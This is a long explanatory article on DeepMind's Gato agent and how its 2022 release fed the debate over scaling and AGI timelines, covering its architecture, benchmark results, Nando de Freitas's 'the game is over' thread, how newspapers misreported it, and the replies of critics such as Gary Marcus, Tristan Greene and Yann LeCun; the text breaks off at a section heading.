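# Gato's reception and the AGI timeline debate, 2022 to 2026

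## What Gato was and what the scaling hypothesis said in spring 2022

Gato is a neural network that DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory in London, made public on 12 May 2022. It could play Atari games, caption photographs, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a real robot arm. DeepMind called it a generalist agent, meaning one network with one set of weights that acts in many different environments. It soon became central to an argument about how close artificial general intelligence was. Nando de Freitas, one of Gato's senior authors, wrote that "the game is over", and critics replied that Gato did not show this. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date of "weakly general AI" moved sharply earlier.

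Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do most or all of the intellectual tasks people can do. Some definitions require only that a system pass a fixed list of tests, while others require expert skill in nearly every occupation, so a predicted date for AGI means little unless the reader knows which definition was used.

### How Gato worked

Gato is a transformer, a type of neural network that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues proposed in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) and tested on translation. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, which are units of text, image, observation or action, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. For each position in the sequence, it computes how much weight to give the other positions available to it, which is the "attention" of the title. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make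 its predictions fit the data better. Parameter count is the usual measure of a model's size, and Gato has 1.18 billion parameters. A language model is a network trained this way to predict the next piece of text.

Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, kept the machinery of a language model and widened what goes into it. Their scheme turns every kind of data into tokens:

- Text becomes pieces of words from a vocabulary of 32,000.
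- An image becomes a row of patches, each 16 by 16 pixels, in reading order.
- A button press becomes a whole number from 0 to 1,023.
- A continuous quantity, such as the torque at a robot's joint, goes onto a scale from −1 to 1 and then into one of 1,024 equal bins.

Gato represents each time step of a game as a sequence of tokens containing the observation, a separator and the action, in that order. To play, Gato receives a prompt, by default a recording of a successful attempt at the same task, followed by the first observation. It then produces an action one token at a time. Software converts those tokens into a button press or a joint movement, the environment advances one step, and the next observation is added to the sequence. Gato can process at most 1,024 tokens at once.

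The training loss is that of a language model with a mask added:

$$L(\theta, B) = -\sum_{b}\sum_{l} m(b,l)\,\log p_\theta(s_l \mid s_1, \dots, s_{l-1})$$

Here $s_l$ is the token at position $l$ of sequence $b$ in the batch $B$, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that a network with parameters $\theta$ assigns to that token. The mask $m$ equals 1 if the token is text or an action and 0 otherwise. Gato was therefore trained to predict text and actions, but not observations.

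For the simulated tasks, Gato learned from the recorded play of specialist agents, each trained on its task by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward). Reed and colleagues found it effective to keep only the episodes that earned at least 80% of the specialist's best sustained return. Gato was trained to reproduce the recorded actions, a method called imitation learning. The researchers chose this method for simplicity and saw no reason in principle why reinforcement learning would not work too. Training this way requires someone to first build an agent that can already do the task.

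Gato's training set covered 604 tasks, of which 596 were control tasks and eight were collections of text and images. About three quarters of the control tasks came from three families: 254 from DM Lab, a set of three-dimensional navigation environments; 110 from versions of the DM Control Suite, a physics benchmark; and 79 from Atari games. Control data filled 85.3% of the average training batch, against 6.7% for plain text. Over a million training steps, each with 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, Gato trained on about 35 billion tokens of text, which was very little for a system meant to chat.

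### What it could do

Reed and colleagues ran Gato 50 times on each simulated control task and scored it on a scale where random play is 0% and the specialist that Gato had copied is 100%. Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. The 604 include text and image collections, which have no specialist to compare with, so this fraction slightly understates how often Gato passed 50% on the control tasks. A score of 50% is halfway between random play and the specialist, which can be close to competent play or far from it, depending on the task. The score doesn't directly compare Gato with humans.

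Gato matched or beat the average human score on 23 of the 51 games in the main Atari set, and on 11 of those it scored more than twice the human average. The specialist agents that had produced its training data still did better than Gato.

Gato's results elsewhere were uneven. On Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, it passed 50% of the expert score on 44 of 45 tasks and 80% on 35, but 90% on only three. On the standard DM Control Suite, it passed 50% of the expert score on 21 of 30 tasks, although it had trained on all 30. On the hardest level of BabyAI, where an agent follows written instructions in a grid world, it scored 75%. Two earlier systems trained only on that level, with a million demonstrations, scored 77% and 90%.

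The test on the real robot was harder because the blocks it had to stack had shapes that were missing from its training data. Gato succeeded in 50.2% of attempts on average, against 49% for the best comparable published system. Its success rate varied by group of shapes, from 24.5% to 76.5%. Matching a system built for stacking was a respectable result for a network that also played Atari, but Gato still failed about half the time.

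Gato's dialogue and captions were weak. In the examples DeepMind chose for the opening illustration, Gato correctly names the capital of France, but when asked for a poem it replies that it does not know exactly what to write. One of its captions reads "three giraffes some brown and green grass some bushes". The small share of text in its training data and the small size of the network probably both contributed.

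### The hypothesis, and why the model was small

Reed and colleagues wanted to test whether one agent could learn a large number of tasks and then adapt to even more with little extra data. This kind of adaptation usually means fine-tuning, in which an already trained model is trained further on a small set of examples of the new task. How quickly this works depends on transfer, the effect that training on one task has on performance at another. Transfer is positive if the earlier training helps and negative if it hurts. Reed and colleagues ran experiments on fine-tuning and model size, and those experiments matter more to the later argument than the number of tasks does.

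"A Generalist Agent" predicted that a general agent could be built by scaling up data, computation and parameters while continually broadening the range of training tasks, "towards covering any task, behavior and embodiment of interest". The same passage acknowledged that no agent can excel at every imaginable control task, especially tasks far outside its training data. People who speak of AGI usually mean an agent that can cope with whatever it encounters, rather than one that covers more tasks because its makers keep adding them to the training set.

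Gato was deliberately small for its time, at about 1.2 billion parameters. The robot arm it controlled needed a new command 20 times a second, which left 50 milliseconds to read the cameras and produce an action token by token. Larger networks take longer to produce each token, so Reed and colleagues chose roughly the largest size that could control a real robot in real time. They expected this limit to rise as hardware improved.

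Gato set off a dispute about scale, though it was not an especially large model itself. The introduction to *A Generalist Agent* relied on other people's research, most of it about text, to support the claim that scaling up would improve performance.

### Where the scaling hypothesis came from

The scaling hypothesis is the view that larger models, more data and more computation, with little new theory, are enough to reach general intelligence. Its best-known precursor is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton reviewed seventy years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation win in the end, "and by a large margin". His cases were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each, researchers had built their own understanding of the problem into their programs, which helped for a while, but simpler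 methods using far more computation later overtook them. The lesson is bitter because the researchers' insight turned out to matter so little. Within a week, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a reply, *A Better Lesson* (2019).

Sutton's lesson is weaker than the scaling hypothesis. He said that two kinds of method, search and learning, tend to win as computation gets cheaper. This doesn't imply that the methods of 2019 would be enough, or that a network that predicts text is the right thing to enlarge.

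The numbers came in January 2020 from researchers at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models of many sizes, from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and recorded the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. The loss fell along a smooth curve, a power law:

$$L(N) = (N_c/N)^{0.076}$$

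where $N$ is the number of parameters and $N_c$ is a constant. Similar curves held for the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for the computation spent on training, with an exponent of 0.050. The shape of the network, deep or wide, hardly mattered.

The exponents are small, so doubling the parameters cuts the loss by only about 5%. On the fitted curves, halving the loss would take roughly 9,000 times as many parameters or a million times as much computation. The regularity of the trends impressed people. They ran over more than six orders of magnitude without visible bending, so a laboratory could estimate beforehand what a larger model would gain. Kaplan and colleagues added that the curves must flatten at some point before the loss reaches zero. A later textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), describes such a law as a local empirical model whose slopes differ from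 one setting to another, and warns against taking it for a universal theorem.

GPT-3 was persuasive evidence that scaling could extend a model's abilities, which a falling loss alone does not show. Brown, Mann and colleagues at OpenAI described it in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). It had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier language model of its type, and could attempt a new task from an instruction and a few examples in its prompt, with no fine-tuning. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it answered 64.3% of questions correctly with no examples and 71.2% with several, matching the best fine-tuned systems that worked under the same conditions. Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller models and found that performance on most tasks rose fairly smoothly with size, and that larger models made better use of examples. GPT-3 still did poorly on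 some tasks, notably tests of whether one sentence follows from another. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a summary of a workshop on GPT-3, records that participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from more parameters and more data. Several expected the trend to continue well beyond GPT-3.

Writers outside the journals argued most openly that scaling would lead to AGI. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *scaling hypothesis*, called the benefits of scale "the secret of AGI" and described intelligence as simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to diverse experience on a large enough scale. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, another essay from the years after GPT-3, a skeptic accepted the predicted fall in loss but disagreed about what it would achieve. The skeptic expected bigger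 models to produce more text that sounds like abstract reasoning, but little to come of it, and allowed that they might one day serve as parts of an AGI.

### The results of March and April 2022

Gato followed several other AI results in spring 2022. The one most relevant to the scaling laws came in March, when Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, corrected Kaplan's advice on how to divide compute between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of any extra compute into size, so that ten times the compute would go to a model 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann's group at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion. They attributed part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule (how the training steps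 shrink over a run), which the earlier study had kept the same for runs of different lengths.

DeepMind tested this result by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. Chinchilla used the same amount of computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, and beat it on a large range of tests. This was good news for believers in scale, because it meant that much of the computation spent on existing models had been wasted and that the same amount could produce better ones. It also meant that progress would use up text much faster than Kaplan's rule had suggested.

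Three more systems followed in April. PaLM, a Google language model, had 540 billion parameters, according to *A Generalist Agent*. OpenAI's DALL-E 2, described in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal et al., 2022), produced detailed pictures from written captions. DeepMind's *Flamingo* (2022) took images together with text as input and learned new visual tasks from a few examples.

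Anyone who changed their mind about AGI in mid-May 2022 had seen much more than Gato. In *scaling hypothesis revisited*, Gwern later listed Gato with Chinchilla, Flamingo and PaLM as things that DeepMind and Google Brain had achieved by prioritizing scale. Gato is an odd fit in that list because it was so small. Chinchilla had about 60 times as many parameters, and PaLM had more than 450 times as many.

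## The claim that "the game is over" and the replies to it

The public argument over Gato began on 13 May 2022, when the technology site The Next Web ran *DeepMind’s astounding new ‘Gato’ AI makes me fear humans will never achieve AGI* (2022), an opinion piece by one of its editors, Tristan Greene. By AGI he meant an AI that could do and learn anything a human could, given the same access. Greene thought Gato might be the most advanced system of its kind, and this depressed him. DeepMind had worked on AGI for over a decade and OpenAI since 2015, but he thought neither had solved the first problem on the way, "building an AI that can learn new things without training". Despite the "never" in the headline, he wrote in the text only that AGI did not look likely "in our lifetimes".

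Nando de Freitas answered the next day in a thread of three Twitter posts. He linked to the piece without naming its author and wrote, "My opinion: It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" Greene then reproduced the whole thread in a second article for The Next Web, along with his reply.

### What de Freitas wrote

In the opening post de Freitas listed eight things to work on, in a word or two each and with no explanation. Going by the usual meaning of the terms in machine learning, he was asking for models that are:

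- "Bigger", with more parameters.
- "Safer", which has no direct bearing on ability. Answering questions about the thread, he called safety "probably the biggest challenge we face".
- "Compute efficient", getting more from the same computation, as DeepMind had just done with Chinchilla.
- "Faster at sampling", so that each output token takes less time, which would let a robot use a larger network.
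- Equipped with "smarter memory" than Gato's 1,024 tokens.
- Trained on "more modalities", meaning more kinds of data, such as sound or video.
- Trained on "INNOVATIVE DATA", in capitals, presumably from sources other than ready-made specialist agents.
- "On/offline", which probably means learning from live experience as well as from recordings like Gato's.

Only one of the eight challenges is size, and larger models are slower to sample from, so someone has to find designs that reconcile size with speed. De Freitas accepted this. "Solving these scaling challenges is what will deliver AGI," he wrote in the second post, adding that research on them was needed. His example was S4, a type of network built to handle very long sequences. Training a version of Gato with a thousand times as many parameters would not, by itself, have met his description.

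De Freitas said research on memory was needed, but "Philosophy about symbols isn't." A symbol here is a discrete item, such as a word, a number or a variable, which a program combines with others by explicit rules. In a long-running debate, some researchers think that neural networks will never reason reliably unless their designers build in a way to do this. De Freitas replied, without giving examples, that symbols are "tools in the world" and that big networks have "no issue creating them and manipulating them". On this view, a network would learn algebra or a programming language much as a person does, by coming to use something that already exists outside it.

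In his third post, de Freitas wrote that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, "is right" and added a cat emoji (*gato* is Spanish for cat), but he did not explain what Sutskever was right about. He wrote that Sutton was right too, but that the lesson Sutton had called bitter was sweet. He said he had learned it a decade earlier from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks then at Google.

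The breadth of the list makes de Freitas's claim easier to defend but less informative. A critic who says AGI needs better memory is agreeing with him. If a laboratory reached AGI in 2040 with a memory design that nobody had imagined in 2022, he could count it as a success for scaling, and his opponents could fairly count it as the new idea they had been asking for. The claim is more definite about what it excludes, since de Freitas thought the field already had its main ideas and did not need a theory of symbols to complete them.

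De Freitas gave no date and did not define AGI. When Alex Dimakis, a machine learning researcher, asked how far Gato was from passing a real Turing test, he replied, "Far still." In a Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through conversation.

### The headlines, and what DeepMind said

Newspapers presented one researcher's opinion as a company announcement. The headline of the Independent's *‘The Game is Over’* (Cuthbertson, 2022) continued "Google's DeepMind says it is on verge of achieving human-level AI". Cuthbertson reported that Gato needed "to just be scaled up" and that de Freitas considered AGI an inevitability, a word de Freitas had not used in the thread. The article also joined the first two posts into one quotation and left out the word "scaling", the reference to S4 and the remark about symbols. Readers could hardly have known from the article that de Freitas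 was calling for more research. Cuthbertson did include the "Far still" reply, which contradicts the headline.

Futurism ran the headline *Google Says It's Closing in on Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, though the article's writer, Al-Sibai, conceded that DeepMind "hasn't gone so far" as to say this of Gato. She also read "Ilya is right" as an endorsement of Sutskever's claim that some neural networks may already be "slightly conscious". The rest of the thread is about scale, so the phrase more likely meant that Sutskever was right about scale. The Daily Mail's story, *The game is over* (2022), again attributed the words to DeepMind, though it also quoted Greene and the ZDNet columnist Tiernan Ray, who thought Gato "not so great on several tasks". B&T, an Australian trade magazine, used the headline *The Robo-pocalypse Is Upon Us*.

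This confusion affected how people judged the claim. In a comment on Slashdot's *DeepMind Unveils 'Gato' AI Capable of Completing a Wide Range of Complex Tasks*, which relayed the Independent's story, one reader wrote "They're lying to pump their stock" and said they were a century away from what they claimed. The charge would be serious if DeepMind had announced human-level AI, but it had not.

On 23 May, MIT Technology Review published a more careful account, *The hype around DeepMind’s new AI model misses what’s actually cool about it*. It partly blamed the hype on the word "generalist", which is easily confused with "general" intelligence. When the magazine asked two of de Freitas's co-authors whether Gato was heading toward AGI, neither would say. Jackie Kay compared such predictions to predicting the stock market, and Scott Reed said, "hopefully we get there someday." Other interviewees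 objected to the excitement itself. Emmanuel Kahembwe, an AI and robotics researcher, said that it deprived other research topics of money and attention, and Vilas Dhar, who runs a charity that funds AI projects, called AGI a distraction from present problems. Both may be right, but their complaints are about priorities and would hold even if de Freitas were correct about scale.

DeepMind's blog post on Gato described a "multi-modal, multi-task, multi-embodiment generalist policy" (a policy is a rule for choosing actions). The company had been cautious about scale before. When it presented its language model Gopher in December 2021, Fortune (2021) reported that DeepMind's researchers did not necessarily accept that ever-larger language models would lead to human-like intelligence. They did not think "language or scale is the only way to go" and saw both as part of a broader portfolio.

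Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, came closer to de Freitas's position that summer in *Demis Hassabis* (2022), a Lex Fridman Podcast episode published on 1 July. He said that language models predict the next word, whereas Gato predicts potentially any action or any token, "and it's just the beginning really". He added that Gato could be called DeepMind's most general agent so far, that it could be scaled up "massively more", and that the company was "in the middle of doing that". Gwern, who posted a transcript of the passage, found no other mention of Gato in the interview. Hassabis did not say that size would be enough, and his proposed test for AI required human-level performance or better on thousands, perhaps millions, of tasks covering the whole range of human thought.

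By this time people were arguing about whether Gato was AGI, whether it was evidence about how to reach AGI, and whether scaling would be enough to reach it. An answer to one of these questions did not settle the others. Murray Shanahan, a senior scientist at DeepMind, wrote "Maybe scaling is enough. Maybe", as quoted in The Decoder's *Is Gato a precursor for general artificial intelligence?*. But he saw little in Gato to suggest that it was, and he was glad that his colleagues were "working in multiple directions". Someone else could have believed firmly in scaling because of GPT-3 and Chinchilla and thought that Gato added nothing to the case for it.

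### Whether Gato was AGI

Nobody prominent in the exchange claimed that Gato was AGI, which is consistent with De Freitas's "Far still" and a thread about the work that remained. Much of the criticism nevertheless argued that it was not. Greene wrote that Gato was no more a path to AGI than Siri or Alexa. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, told MIT Technology Review that Gato was "far from being 'intelligent'". In his second article for The Next Web, Greene argued that Gato, DALL-E and GPT-3 all needed heavy filtering before the public could use them and could not consistently produce solid results.

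These statements were true, at least in 2022, and de Freitas could have agreed with each of them. They respond to the headline in The Independent.

It was also unclear what "AGI" meant. In *Closer to AGI?*, an essay for the technical publisher O'Reilly, Mike Loukides asked how anyone would recognise AGI without a good definition of intelligence. He suggested that intelligence requires agency, the capacity to want one thing over another. A child can refuse to do homework and a dog can refuse to sit, but Gato cannot decide that it would rather play chess. The obvious reply is that most people in this argument used "AGI" to describe what a system can do. By their definition, a system that could do every job a person can would be AGI even if it never objected to a job and so lacked agency in Loukides's sense.

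### Whether Gato was evidence about AGI

Greene's best-known argument was that Gato was more like a games console that can store 600 games than like one game that can be played in 600 ways. He called it "a bunch of pre-trained, narrow models bundled neatly" and found nothing in the research paper that amounted to "even a glance in the right direction for AGI".

Training on every task adjusted the same parameters in Gato, so the comparison to a console is wrong as a description of how it works. A console keeps its games in separate files, and deleting one doesn't change the others. MIT Technology Review considered Gato's shared training the real achievement. It contrasted Gato with AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier game-playing program, which could learn Go, chess and shogi but had to forget one before learning the next. Gato learned its tasks together and could switch between them, which the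 magazine called a small but significant advance.

A better version of Greene's comparison still holds after the correction. One network can hold 600 skills without any of them helping the others, and in that case sharing the weights does little besides save storage. Forum commentators argued at length about transfer, meaning whether learning one task helped Gato with another, and Gato's experiments partly measured it.

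Mike Cook, of the research collective Knives and Paintbrushes, told TechCrunch why Gato looked more impressive than it was, and Greene quoted his remarks in The Next Web. Cook said that writing text and moving a robot seem very different to people, but that for the model the difference isn't much greater than the one between English and Python code, which GPT-3 already handles. He said an outsider sees the variety and supposes that the system could also make a cup of tea, or easily learn another ten or fifty tasks, "and it can't do that".

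Cook is right about the cup of tea, but a believer in scaling could use his comparison with Python to support their own case. If a network treats joint movements as another language, then the methods that improved language models should improve robots too, and the scaling curves researchers measured on text might extend to action. Hassabis made much the same observation about prediction and drew the hopeful conclusion.

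Jacob Andreas, who works on language and AI at MIT, stated the objection most precisely. He told MIT Technology Review that Gato was a generalist because it could do many things, but that a general AI would adapt meaningfully to tasks unlike those in its training. He added, "We're still quite far from being able to do that." Unlike the console comparison, his claim is about an ability that can be tested, and the Gato team had tested a limited form of it by fine-tuning the network on tasks it had not seen.

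Critics also pointed to Gato's scores. Marcus, in Scientific American's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think*, granted that Gato did a decent job on every reported task, though "rarely as well as other contemporary systems". That is reason enough for a user to choose another system, but it matters less to a forecaster, who needs to know whether the gap to the specialists would narrow as Gato's small network grew. DeepMind had trained Gato in three sizes, and the largest clearly performed best. The Decoder thought de Freitas's hope understandable given this result and the leaps that much larger language models had made.

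Given what was public in May 2022, Gato was fair evidence that one training method could cover text, pictures and movement in a single network. It was much weaker evidence about learning unfamiliar tasks, which was what Greene, Cook and Andreas cared about. Shanahan, who worked at DeepMind and had no reason to belittle its results, similarly wrote that he saw "very little in Gato" to suggest that scaling alone would bring human-level generalisation.

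### Whether scaling is enough

De Freitas hardly argued for his view, but a strong case could be made from other people's work. Text prediction had improved smoothly as language models grew, and GPT-3 had gained abilities that nobody had separately trained into it. Gato applied the same approach to games and robotics with fewer than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, so there was plenty of room to grow. Its most visible weaknesses (short memory, clumsy text, dependence on recordings) matched items on de Freitas's list, and each looked like a problem that researchers knew how to work on. Sceptics also had a poor record. Scott Alexander's June 2022 blog post *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* described the previous ten years of AI research as a period in which everyone kept expecting the gains from scale to stop, but they continued.

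The argument is weakest at its last step, and each of the serious critics challenged some part of that step. Steady improvement does not show where the improvement will end, and better next-token prediction is only an indirect measure of intelligence.

#### Marcus and the errors that remain

Marcus had begun his campaign against scaling two months before Gato, with an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". He responded to the thread on the morning he read it, in *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, the first essay of his newsletter. "Alt Intelligence" was his name for using huge amounts of data, often taken from human behaviour, as a substitute for intelligence. He called the belief that such systems only need to get bigger "Scaling-Uber-Alles", but admitted that the label was "not entirely fair", since de Freitas knew that size alone was not enough. He also noted that nothing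 on the list came from psychology, linguistics or philosophy, with the possible exception of "smarter memory". In a later piece, *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead*, he declared that he had won his campaign.

Marcus's main argument was about the errors AI models made. DALL-E 2 got the arrangement wrong when asked for a red cube on top of a blue cube. Flamingo held a nonsensical conversation about a picture Shanahan had shown it. Gato's sample outputs mixed "moments of brilliance" with "absolute discomprehension". Marcus acknowledged that people make mistakes too, but said he would take his children to a neurologist if they regularly made mistakes like these. According to Marcus, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Steven Pinker had described failures of this type in 1988. The failures remained even though parameter counts had since grown from millions to trillions and investors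 had spent billions of dollars. He inferred that the models lacked something other than size.

Marcus also used the cubes to dispute de Freitas's claim that big networks have "no issue" with symbols. To draw the cubes correctly, a system has to attach "red" to one and "blue" to the other and keep track of which is on top. This is trivial in a symbolic program, where the description has explicit slots for each object, its colour and its position. Marcus argued that if de Freitas were right, the best image generator of 2022 should have managed two cubes. This is a good counterexample to de Freitas's claim but a weaker one to scaling, because Marcus himself reported that an earlier model did better than DALL-E 2 on the same request. That suggests the fault lay at least partly in the newer model's design.

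Alexander gave the best reply to the argument from errors. He checked Marcus's published lists of mistakes by earlier GPT models and found that later versions had quickly fixed most of them. In an answer that Alexander quotes, Marcus accepted that "for any given example, the probability of a correct answer has gone up", at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3. This is a large concession, because if errors become rarer with each larger model, a believer in scaling would expect some to remain at the sizes of 2022. Alexander claimed only that the failures of much smaller models were not strong evidence that a GPT the size of a human brain would fail to reason as well as a brain.

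Marcus still had a reasonable worry about reliability. In Scientific American he described a driving system that recognised people and stop signs in their usual places but did not slow down when the two appeared in an unfamiliar combination. A falling average error rate is not very reassuring if the remaining errors cluster in situations that nobody thought to include in the training data. This is a reason not to trust such systems with people's lives, though it doesn't show whether larger ones would fail in the same situations.

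Two more of Marcus's arguments challenged Sutton's lesson, which he called half right. He argued first that nearly all working software, from browsers to spreadsheets, still depends on the kind of human engineering Sutton had dismissed, and that a program called Flash Fill uses classical techniques to learn what a spreadsheet user wants from one example. That is true, but a network that treats symbols as tools could use the spreadsheet. His second argument was about induction. A strategy's success on some problems does not guarantee its success on all problems. De Freitas gave no answer to this in the thread, and according to a later newsletter by Marcus he never replied to the essay.

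In that newsletter, written later in 2022, Marcus set out three specific ways in which scaling might run out, all from work he had seen within a single week:

- The world may not contain enough data. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen had offered a proof that language models of the current type would need an infeasible amount of text to extract meaning from it. Marcus warned that the proof made too many assumptions to be taken as gospel.
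- The world may not have enough computing power. By one unpublished estimate, to which he was contributing, scaling up to meet a large collection of language tests called Big Bench would take over a quarter of the electricity that the United States used in 2022.
- Some abilities may not improve with size. Ruis and colleagues had tested whether models understand that "I wore gloves", in answer to "Did you leave fingerprints?", means no. The best model scored 80.6%, and for most models size made little difference.

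This is a better argument than the list of blunders because its claims could each be proved false. The energy estimate assumes that efficiency won't improve, but efficiency was on de Freitas's list and Chinchilla had just improved it. Marcus inferred from the gloves test that performance might level off at about 80%, but 80.6% was the best result on a single date, which isn't enough to show a ceiling. The flat results for most of the models were more worrying for the scaling side than the top score was.

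#### Learning from less

Greene wanted an AI that learns new things without training. In *The Long Uncertain Road to Artificial General Intelligence*, a follow-up essay for Undark in June, Greene (2022) asked for "an entirely new conceptual approach" and guessed that AGI would arrive around the early to middle 2100s. In a passage that The Wire Science also carried, he added that an AGI should be able to obtain its own data, and called transformers "librarians" that are only as good as the libraries they were given. De Freitas's "on/offline" appears to cover at least part of this, since an agent that learns from its own actions collects data as it goes.

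No human meets Greene's demand if it is taken literally, as an exchange among Slashdot readers showed. One wrote that a person told to put red blocks on the left and yellow blocks on the right can do it without seeing an example, and that no neural network could. Another replied that a newborn can't do it either, and that an adult has had years of training in colours, sides and blocks. A third pointed to CLIP, an OpenAI system that can sort images given only a list of category names. But CLIP had first trained on 400 million pictures with text, which would take a person more than twelve years to see at one picture a second.

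The stronger complaint concerns how much training a system needs. Kevlin Henney developed it in *Scaling False Peaks* (2022), another O'Reilly essay, published in August. He estimated that a person reads and hears about a billion words in a lifetime, and a child perhaps ten million before starting to talk, while GPT-3 learned from 45 terabytes of text. A human brain runs on about 12 watts and uses up to 10 megawatt-hours over a lifetime, and training GPT-3 took about a hundred times that much energy. Henney concluded that the way to AGI might lie in scaling down, and he thought he saw a trend in that direction, from 175 billion parameters in GPT-3 to 12 billion in the first DALL-E, 3.5 billion in the second, and 1.2 billion in Gato.

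The figures on human learning are a puzzle for the scaling view, though part of the answer may be that evolution did some of the training in advance. The parameter counts of the four systems do not form a trend, because the systems do different jobs and Gato was kept small enough to control a robot arm in real time. Chinchilla and Gopher make a fairer comparison, but Chinchilla beat the larger Gopher by training on far more text, so the result does not show a model learning from less data.

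Henney argued more broadly that researchers in the field had underestimated before how far they had to go. In the 1950s they thought translating Russian was a matter of dictionary lookups and templates, and in the 1960s Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave undergraduates a summer project to make a computer identify objects through a camera. He also argued that large systems tend to work on different principles from small ones. A shop can run on spreadsheets, but nobody builds Amazon by making the spreadsheets bigger. These arguments are a persuasive reason for caution about "the game is over", but they have less force against the measured curves, because early translation researchers had no record of steady gains over many orders of magnitude to extrapolate from.

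Loukides worried about how much an AGI would have to know. GPT-3 had written that a Methodist conference took place every year, when it takes place every four years, and he doubted that more text would fix such mistakes. The missing facts might fill only a few gigabytes, but there could be millions of subjects like this one, each needing its own data. He preferred a general model with extra training for each profession. The problem is less severe if a system can look things up, as a person would check a conference calendar, and "smarter memory" could include that. His energy figures are also a weaker objection than he intended. He estimated that training GPT-3 took about a thousandth of the energy the Large Hadron Collider uses in a year. A model that took a thousand times as much energy to train would therefore use about as much as the collider does in a year, which is a lot of electricity,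 but a rich company or a government could easily pay for it.

Andreas told MIT Technology Review that current models lack "lifelong learning". More data would not obviously solve this. Something a person is taught once can affect every later decision they make. A network like Gato has fixed parameters once training ends, so it retains new information only while that information stays in its input. A longer input would postpone the problem. Solving it would probably take a new method, although de Freitas could again have replied that this was what he meant by "smarter memory".

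#### LeCun and the missing concepts

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, accepted more of the case for scaling than the other critics did and drew a more careful conclusion. On 17 May he posted what he called "a few obvious facts", preserved in the blog entry *Human Level AI* (2022). He wrote that there is no such thing as AGI, because even humans are specialised, and that "human-level AI" is a better name for the goal. He said the field was making some progress toward it, and that scaling up was "necessary but not sufficient" because some fundamental concepts were still missing. A few of these might be found soon, he added, but nobody knew how many there were.

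The Decoder reproduces his list of what machines still had to learn to do. They had to discover how the world works by watching it, as babies do, and predict how their own actions would change it. They had to form abstract representations that let them predict far ahead, and cope with a world that is never fully predictable. They also had to plan by breaking large tasks into smaller ones. All of this had to be compatible with gradient-based learning, the method of small, repeated adjustments used to train every network discussed here.

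The last condition separates LeCun from Marcus. LeCun wanted new ideas within deep learning and, in the words O'Reilly quotes, mentioned symbol manipulation only as something "a few others believe" is necessary. His list also describes a gap in Gato's training, which left observations out of the loss. Gato therefore learned which actions to copy but never had to predict how the world would respond. A supporter of scaling could answer that DeepMind need only include observations in the loss and add a lot of video, which would count as "more modalities" and "innovative data". LeCun would probably not have accepted this, since he wanted prediction in "abstract spaces" rather than prediction of the next patch of an image. Gato's published results could not settle the central disagreement between him and de Freitas, which is whether such abstract representations emerge when a network predicts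 enough data or whether someone first has to invent a way of learning them.

In *AGI vs. Human-Level AI*, Choe (2022) criticized LeCun's list for omitting evolution, the shape of the body, and the way people change their surroundings by making tools, farming and building.

LeCun's final point was that "we can't predict how long it's going to take". This follows from his previous point, since nobody can say when the last missing idea will arrive without knowing how many are missing. It is a problem both for anyone who took "the game is over" as a reason to expect AGI soon and for Greene, whose estimate of the 2100s also assumes some idea of how much is left to find.

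## What Gato's own results showed about scale and transfer

Jacob Andreas and Mike Cook doubted that Gato could learn tasks unlike those it had trained on, and de Freitas expected its faults to shrink as such networks grew. DeepMind had tested both claims on a small scale. *A Generalist Agent* compares networks of three sizes and reports the results of fine-tuning networks on four tasks missing from their training data. It also describes teaching the robot arm a new way to stack blocks, and reports how well a network of Gato's size plays Atari games when trained only on them.

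### Three sizes of one network

Reed and colleagues trained the same design with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters. They scored each network by averaging its expert-normalized scores within each domain (Atari, Meta-World and so on) and then across domains, so that the 254 DM Lab tasks would not dominate the result. After the same number of training tokens, the larger networks scored clearly higher.

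That was a good reason to expect a somewhat larger Gato to copy its teachers more faithfully, but a poor guide to a far larger one. Gato had 15 times as many parameters as the smallest network, whereas the language models behind Kaplan's curves differed in size by a factor of about two million. A simple formula for a score that rises toward a ceiling is

$$S(N) = S_\infty - aN^{-b}$$

where $S(N)$ is the score of a network with $N$ parameters, $S_\infty$ is the ceiling, and $a$ and $b$ set how quickly the score approaches it. The formula has three unknowns, so three networks are just enough to fix them and leave no fourth network to check the result. With a little noise in the scores, a ceiling slightly above Gato's score and a ceiling far above it could fit about equally well.

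The measure also limits what the comparison can show. A network that copied every teacher perfectly would score about 100%, and training by imitation does little to push the score much higher. The average also included only tasks used in training. The results therefore concern how well larger networks reproduce known skills, and Greene could have accepted them and still kept his comparison with a games console. They also don't show that a larger network was the best use of computation, since it needs more computation to process the same number of tokens.

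### Four tasks kept out of training

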